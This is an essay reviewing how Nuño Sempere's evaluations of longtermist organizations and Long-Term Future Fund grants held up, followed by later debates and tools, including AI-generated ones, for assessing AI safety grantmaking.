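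Sempere said less about the remaining three organizations. He was confused about the value of the Global Priorities Institute's papers, but thought that academic prestige might eventually help the institute influence policy. The Simon Institute was new, and he suggested funding it for two years and then reassessing it, because a few new organizations probably achieve far more than the rest. He quoted colleagues who described the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as "a hat which sometimes people wear", and doubted that it had enough staff for its five causes.

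### What happened to them

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on April 16, 2024. According to FHI, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. In The Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, FHI's Anders Sandberg blamed a "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy" for the difficulties of its final years.

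The closure is little evidence against Sempere's high opinion of FHI's research, since these accounts blame administration and not the quality of the work. The freeze is more relevant to his evaluation, because it had begun before he wrote. He described FHI as having "expanded a lot recently" and apparently still expanding, and he thought it might be a good place to donate if it needed money. A donor would have wanted to know that FHI couldn't freely raise funds or hire. The freeze may also explain why so many of the people on Manheim's list were students, contractors or employees of other organizations.

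The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. By then it had held 20 academic workshops and published many papers, and graduates of its economics program had gone on to universities including Stanford and MIT. This record is relevant to Sempere's question about whether the institute could attract promising economists, but it doesn't settle whether the work would influence policy, which he expected to take much longer.

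CSER was still active in March 2024, when it published a statement by its researchers and collaborators on the goals and values of their field (CSER, 2024). FHI, which Sempere had rated far above CSER, closed a month later. This hardly refutes his ratings, because an institute's survival depends on its university and funders as well as its research.

Sempere proposed judging CSET by looking back after Biden's first term to see how many of its recommendations the government had carried out. The government did adopt one important policy that CSET wanted. Two of the testimonies Sempere read had favored controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the United States imposed broad restrictions on selling such equipment to China. But CSET was far from the only group calling for this, and Sempere had been uneasy about research that treated AI as a race with China, so the policy's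 adoption doesn't show how much CSET contributed or whether the result was good.

FLI had much more money than it appeared to. Sempere knew of a $25 million grant program financed by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. But Buterin's 2021 gift to FLI, made in cryptocurrency, was worth about $665 million on paper, more than ten times as much as the two Open Philanthropy grants to CSET combined. Sempere had been unsure whether FLI would continue its policy work. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which drew tens of thousands of signatures.

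The parliamentary group offers the best test because Hilton re-rated the successes it had reported. He used three measures: how far each change advanced the group's goals, what share of the work the group had done, and how likely it was that the change would not have happened without the group. The last two can differ a lot. If ten organizations each take one necessary step, their shares of the work add up to 100%, yet removing any one of them would have prevented the change.

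| Reported success | Size of the step | Group's share of the work | Chance it would not have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords committee and government review of risk assessment | High, later medium | 50% | 67% |
| Plans for a Scottish commissioner for future generations | Medium, later low | 95%, later 45% | 95% |

The government had started to assess some risks over five years instead of two, but it had made little progress on accountability and had not publicly changed its spending rules. Scotland still had no commissioner. Founders Pledge had cited the Lords committee, the review of risk assessment and the Scottish commitments as evidence of the group's success. These are Hilton's own ratings of work he was proud of, but he lowered them. Sempere's more cautious description of the group as promising preparation has proved fairly accurate.

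The group stopped for reasons other than Sempere's three downsides. Hilton's colleague Caroline Baylon was running it alone when a family emergency took her to the United States in early 2024. The group had no steady funding to hire cover, and in March it lost its registration. It was running events again by November 2025. Under Baylon it had also turned toward defense and Ukraine, and Hilton thought effective altruist funders might for a while have been paying for work that didn't closely match their interests. He had expected the group's earlier achievements to fade without follow-up, but found that other organizations had kept pressing the government on them.

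## Evaluating grants, and whether funders want the results

Eight days before his post on the twelve organizations, Sempere published a similar study of grants, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. A grant is in some ways easier to evaluate than an organization because it is a fixed sum for a stated purpose. Sempere looked at the outcomes of grants made in November 2018 and April 2019 by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individuals. The recipients had had at least two years to produce something.

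### What became of 23 grants

Sempere briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each recipient and contacted few people, because he wanted 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He set aside five grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest, and sorted the other 23 by outcome.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
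| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. Those grants received 41% of the money. Sempere nevertheless wrote of a "30 to 40% success rate" and didn't explain the figure. Any such rate is doubtful because there was very little information on six of the grants. If all six succeeded, the rate would be 74%. They averaged $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest. At first Sempere took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he discovered work that was unpublished or just hard to find.

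Sempere found the success rate disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Under "hits-based giving", a funder accepts many failures in the hope that a few big successes will more than make up for them. One commenter thought instead that results this good meant the fund was too cautious. The table doesn't show which view is right, because Sempere judged each grant against its own purpose, so a workshop that took place as planned could rank as high as a research breakthrough. Another commenter pointed out that the results are compatible with a single grant having produced 99% of the value. Sempere agreed that leaving out total value was one of the study's weaker points.

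Sempere published only two of the individual evaluations. One was of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's nine videos since the grant had averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000, and Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year. (The cost of two grants divided by 963,000 views is closer to 8 cents.) He rated the grant more successful than expected, but said its value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, which he couldn't measure. For the other evaluation, of a $50,000 grant to a community center in Moscow, he relied mostly on the organizer's account.

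Sempere kept the rest private because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, and a mistaken one could do even more harm. He had reason to worry, since the study turned out to contain about six minor mistakes besides the two significant ones. But keeping it private meant that outsiders could not correct him the way Denkenberger had on ALLFED. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and some found it "at least somewhat useful". A QURI colleague who read it said that few of the results were surprising, and that people who had already done valuable work mostly went on to do more. If so, a regular reader of the two forums could have guessed many of the ratings.

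Sempere's earlier attempt to estimate the value of the first ten posts to win the EA Forum's prize had gone worse. He had hoped to find a method to help people choose among small and medium-sized projects. His estimates spanned several orders of magnitude, and at least three of the ten contained significant errors.

### Comparing grants with one another

In *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions* (February 2022), Sempere proposed a way to address the problem of units. Evaluators would first measure each kind of work in a narrow unit, such as research quality, and later work out exchange rates to general units, such as percentage points of existential risk. The proposal came partly from his frustration with evaluating longtermist organizations.

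*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, from later that year, was an attempt to evaluate grants without a fixed unit. Six researchers whose judgment Sempere trusted, including Gooen, compared nine grants with one another. Sempere asked them to estimate each grant's counterfactual value, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If another funder would have paid for a successful project anyway, the grant might have been worth little.

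The researchers used two methods:

- **Pairwise comparison.** An app showed them two grants at a time, and they estimated how many times more valuable one was than the other. The answers could contradict each other, and the app derived a single scale from them.
- **A tree.** They compared the grants in each category with a reference grant, and then compared the reference grants with a year's work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. One participant guessed that such a year reduces existential risk by 0.03%.

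They gave their answers as ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. To Sempere's surprise, one person's two ranges for the same grant often didn't overlap, as if someone had answered "10 to 100" with one method and "500 to 1,000" with the other. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, both contain it at least 80% of the time, so they should overlap at least that often. Ranges that often fail to overlap are therefore too narrow, or the two methods led people to estimate different things. Sempere suspected both, because many ranges spanned only a factor of ten and he hadn't made clear whether he wanted a grant's actual value or its expected value, which averages over the ways things could have gone.

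The participants then saw their two sets of estimates side by side, gave a best guess, and about a month later discussed the grants for an hour. Most put the bulk of the value in a single grant. One gave the GovAI grant 71% of the total, 3.3 times as much as the next-highest grant. After the discussion, the six ranges for that grant still differed a lot in width. On a scale where all nine grants add up to about 100, the narrowest ran from 48 to 90 and the widest from 0.1 to 1,000. Another ran from −16 to 54.

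Sempere was pleased that these ranges all overlap, though they do so only between 48 and 54. The widest range is consistent with almost any answer, and the range that starts below zero includes the possibility that the grant did harm. One of the six researchers had read only notes of the discussion.

Sempere considered the participants' convergence a weak but positive sign of accuracy. People who share what they know should come to agree, but they may also agree because of social pressure or deference to the most confident speaker. Sempere had also given all the participants a briefing that included some of his own opinions, which could have made their answers more similar before any discussion. He suggested asking a separate group to rate the same grants independently. That would be a better test, although two groups that read the same forums could still share the same mistakes.

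The experiment took 20 to 40 hours in total, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. Sempere guessed that the effective altruism community made 300 to 1,000 grants a year, which would take half to two full-time staff to evaluate. This estimate was lower than he had expected, and it is probably too low, because he had picked participants who already knew Open Philanthropy's grants to avoid lengthy research. Evaluators of the Long-Term Future Fund's more obscure grants would have to do that research. Sempere recommended the quick method for minor decisions, but for important ones he preferred to model the steps by which a grant has its effect, as he did for GovAI.

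### Why nobody built an evaluator

It seems odd that nobody had hired two people to rate every grant, if two were enough. The commenters in Eevee's 2023 thread mostly blamed a lack of demand. Larks had written yearly reviews of AI alignment research, the last covering 2021, which were the nearest thing to a longtermist charity evaluator. Larks described them as a huge amount of "somewhat painful" work that had helped an unclear number of people. Some donors said they had benefited, sometimes years later. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, but Larks knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result.

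Gooen pointed out that GiveWell serves many small donors, while most longtermist money comes from a few large funders. People skilled at evaluating organizations mostly preferred to work for Open Philanthropy or directly on the problems, and he hadn't seen funders show much interest in paying for evaluation. He also thought candid evaluation was scarce because people in the field were friendly with one another. Sempere agreed with most of this and added that failing to invest in longtermist evaluation seven years earlier had been a mistake.

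Jason thought that to be useful, an evaluator needs a track record, a stable field, and good charities that would otherwise be short of money. He guessed that at least the top 20% of longtermist organizations would find funding anyway. If so, a glowing review of one of them mainly changes who funds it. But critical reviews could still stop money from going to weak projects.

Thomas Larsen, a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, said he would personally love the fund to pay for an evaluator if someone competent applied. He and CEvans disagreed about who should use the results. Larsen thought people can argue well for projects that achieve little, so funders need numbers as a check. He suggested building explicit models, or setting up many cheap prediction markets and having experts investigate a random few in depth. CEvans supported grantmakers making rough estimates to clarify their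 own thinking, but expected a published figure to mislead donors who couldn't see how much it depended on guesswork. He preferred that charities publish their own calculations, so informed readers could see what each one assumes.

The two positions overlap more than they seem to, since both men wanted more explicit estimates from people who understand them. CEvans's worry is justified, because changing one guess in Larsen's example turned a large benefit into a larger harm. But a model that lets readers change the guesses would address much of this worry. Keeping the numbers among experts also has a drawback, since everyone else then has to trust the funders.

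### What grantmakers said

Grantmakers have mostly welcomed outside evaluation without doing much to pay for it. In 2021 the executive director of EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, thanked Sempere for his study and encouraged more people to critique the funds. The director suggested paying $2,000 for any review that earned more than 120 karma on the Forum, regardless of its conclusions, to avoid rewarding flattery. A grantmaker from the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund, responded to Sempere's five steps by saying they could imagine finding such an evaluation either very useful or too brittle to use, but would probably support funding some.

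Three years after Sempere's study, *Review of past grants* examined a $100,000 grant that the Long-Term Future Fund made in July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. The developer had little to show for the money. The fund manager who assessed the application replied that they probably wouldn't make the grant again, and explained that money had been unusually plentiful at the time. When the reviewer wrote that donors expect analysis like GiveWell's, another manager begged readers not to expect this of anyone working on the long-term future, because "such analysis does not exist".

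The people in the discussion also knew little about results, and no one had done a survey. One commenter couldn't name anyone who had gone into AI safety because of a popular game in which an AI turns everything into paperclips, though it drew 450,000 players in 11 days. Another knew several people who had picked up safety ideas from the game, and guessed it was worth more than $100,000. The first commenter did know of people who had gone into the field because of Robert Miles's videos, which is some evidence on the question Sempere had left open.

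Someone else recalled looking in 2022 and finding that EA Funds had made hundreds of grants without publishing a single assessment of the results. Their search had missed an outside evaluation of about two dozen of the grants, presumably Sempere's, and they were surprised to learn of it.

One person in the thread wrote that better public retrospectives on the fund's grants would be a top priority if there were time. Another suggested spending 2–8% of the fund's budget on evaluation, but doubted that donors would like it. The 23 grants in Sempere's study averaged about $35,000, so 2% would be $700 per grant. At $140 an hour, that would pay for five hours, which is enough for his quick method but not for a serious investigation.

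The following year, people were still asking for an evaluator. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for even rough estimates of how much $10 million would reduce the risk of extinction. Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, first replied that nobody had produced any, then corrected himself when others pointed to Sempere's work. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, who had worked at GiveWell, said that AI changes too fast for estimates to stay useful, and that there were probably too few small and medium-sized donors to act on them. An adviser at Longview Philanthropy said that Longview does use cost-effectiveness estimates, but it advises people who give more than $100,000 a year. Austin Chen of Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects, said that such estimates stay private because large funders will get their money whether or not they publish,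 and publishing exposes them to criticism.

### More money than grantmakers

Since then, funding has grown much faster than the number of people who can assess where it should go. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave about $9 million for AI safety in 2017. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) alone gave over $400 million in 2025. For 2026, its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* gives a figure of around $1 billion for AI, while another of its hiring notices gives about the same figure for its spending on AI safety and biological risks combined.

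Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. If together they direct $1 billion a year, each directs $17 million to $33 million on average. Coefficient Giving told applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. These figures come from people trying to recruit grantmakers. One commenter on QURI's closing announcement thought the shortage was avoidable, because funders could multiply their capacity at least a hundredfold by hiring obvious candidates and paying for projects after they succeed.

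Sempere's experiment suggests how much time evaluation would take at this scale. The eight grants whose sizes he listed averaged about $500,000. At that size, $1 billion would fund 2,000 grants, and spending 2.6 to 4.9 hours on each would occupy about three to five people full time for a year. Their salaries would be trivial next to the grants, but if the evaluators came from Hazell's 30 to 60 grantmakers, they would be a noticeable loss.

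### Who publishes quick assessments now

A few people outside the large funders have kept trying to evaluate organizations. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, the product of about 20 hours' work for Manifund, narrowed a field of more than 50 organizations to 13 nonprofits working on making superintelligent AI safe. Six were publicly seeking donations, and the writer was "pretty unsure" how to rank them. A footnote credits Larks and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz with organization-by-organization reviews, and Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, with highlighting particular organizations. Manifund has since published a cost-effectiveness analysis of AI safety YouTubers, but Chen said in April 2026 that it had no others planned.

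He also pointed to grantmaking.ai, a public platform where anyone can review AI safety proposals. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the founders say they hope good reviewers will build a visible record and become grantmakers. In July 2026 the platform opened a $1 million funding round and set aside $100,000 for its best commenters to give away, according to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*. This at least gives people a reason to write reviews, which Larks mostly lacked.

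Others have used AI to do this work. FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasting software, described in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* how it ran the software on 18 funding proposals open at the end of July 2026. For each proposal, the software estimated the chance that an outside body would visibly act on the project's work by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, and the chance if the donor gave the full amount requested. The software ran an average of 78 searches per proposal, and nobody contacted the applicants. The table below shows four of the results, with a last column added to the original.

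| Proposal | Request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation | Gain in points per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (political campaigning) | $1,000,000 | 39% | 70% | 3.1 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $400,000 | 38% | 55% | 4.3 |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 |
| Timaeus (alignment research) | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 |

ControlAI has the largest total gain of the 18, but AI Safety Camp gains over six times as much per dollar. Neither ranking establishes which donation is better, because the organizations are judged on different outcomes. ControlAI is judged on whether 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the United States back its statements, and the Center on Long-Term Risk on whether two outside publications build on its new research. FutureSearch warned that the forecasts are not verdicts on the work. In 2028 anyone will be able to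 check whether the parliamentarians signed, but even better software won't make it possible to score the gain, because nobody will see what would have happened with a different donation.

Gooen tried something broader with LongtermWiki, a reference site that covers organizations, debates and track records in AI safety. The Foresight Institute's page *Ozzie Gooen* lists it as his main project in 2026. Language models write all of it. A basic page costs about $3 to $6 and a better one $10 to $30, far less than an hour of a grantmaker's time. But Gooen warned that any percentage or letter grade without a citation might well be a guess by Claude, the model he mainly used. Such a grade may only repeat an organization's reputation, and readers can't tell whether it does. Sempere ran a similar risk when he deferred to Open Philanthropy, but he at least told readers when he was doing it.

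QURI moved to maintenance mode soon afterward. Gooen announced the change no later than June 19, 2026, and left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He cited limits on his computing budget and his growing concern that transformative AI might arrive soon. QURI has no full-time employees left, but it has enough money to maintain its main software for at least four years. Gooen wrote that raising funds had never been easy, even though QURI mostly asked for much less than $1 million a year. The FTX Future Fund and later a forecasting fund at Coefficient Giving had taken an interest in this kind of work, but both closed fairly quickly. He thought new donors, such as people made rich by Anthropic, might change this, but he hadn't seen it happen yet.
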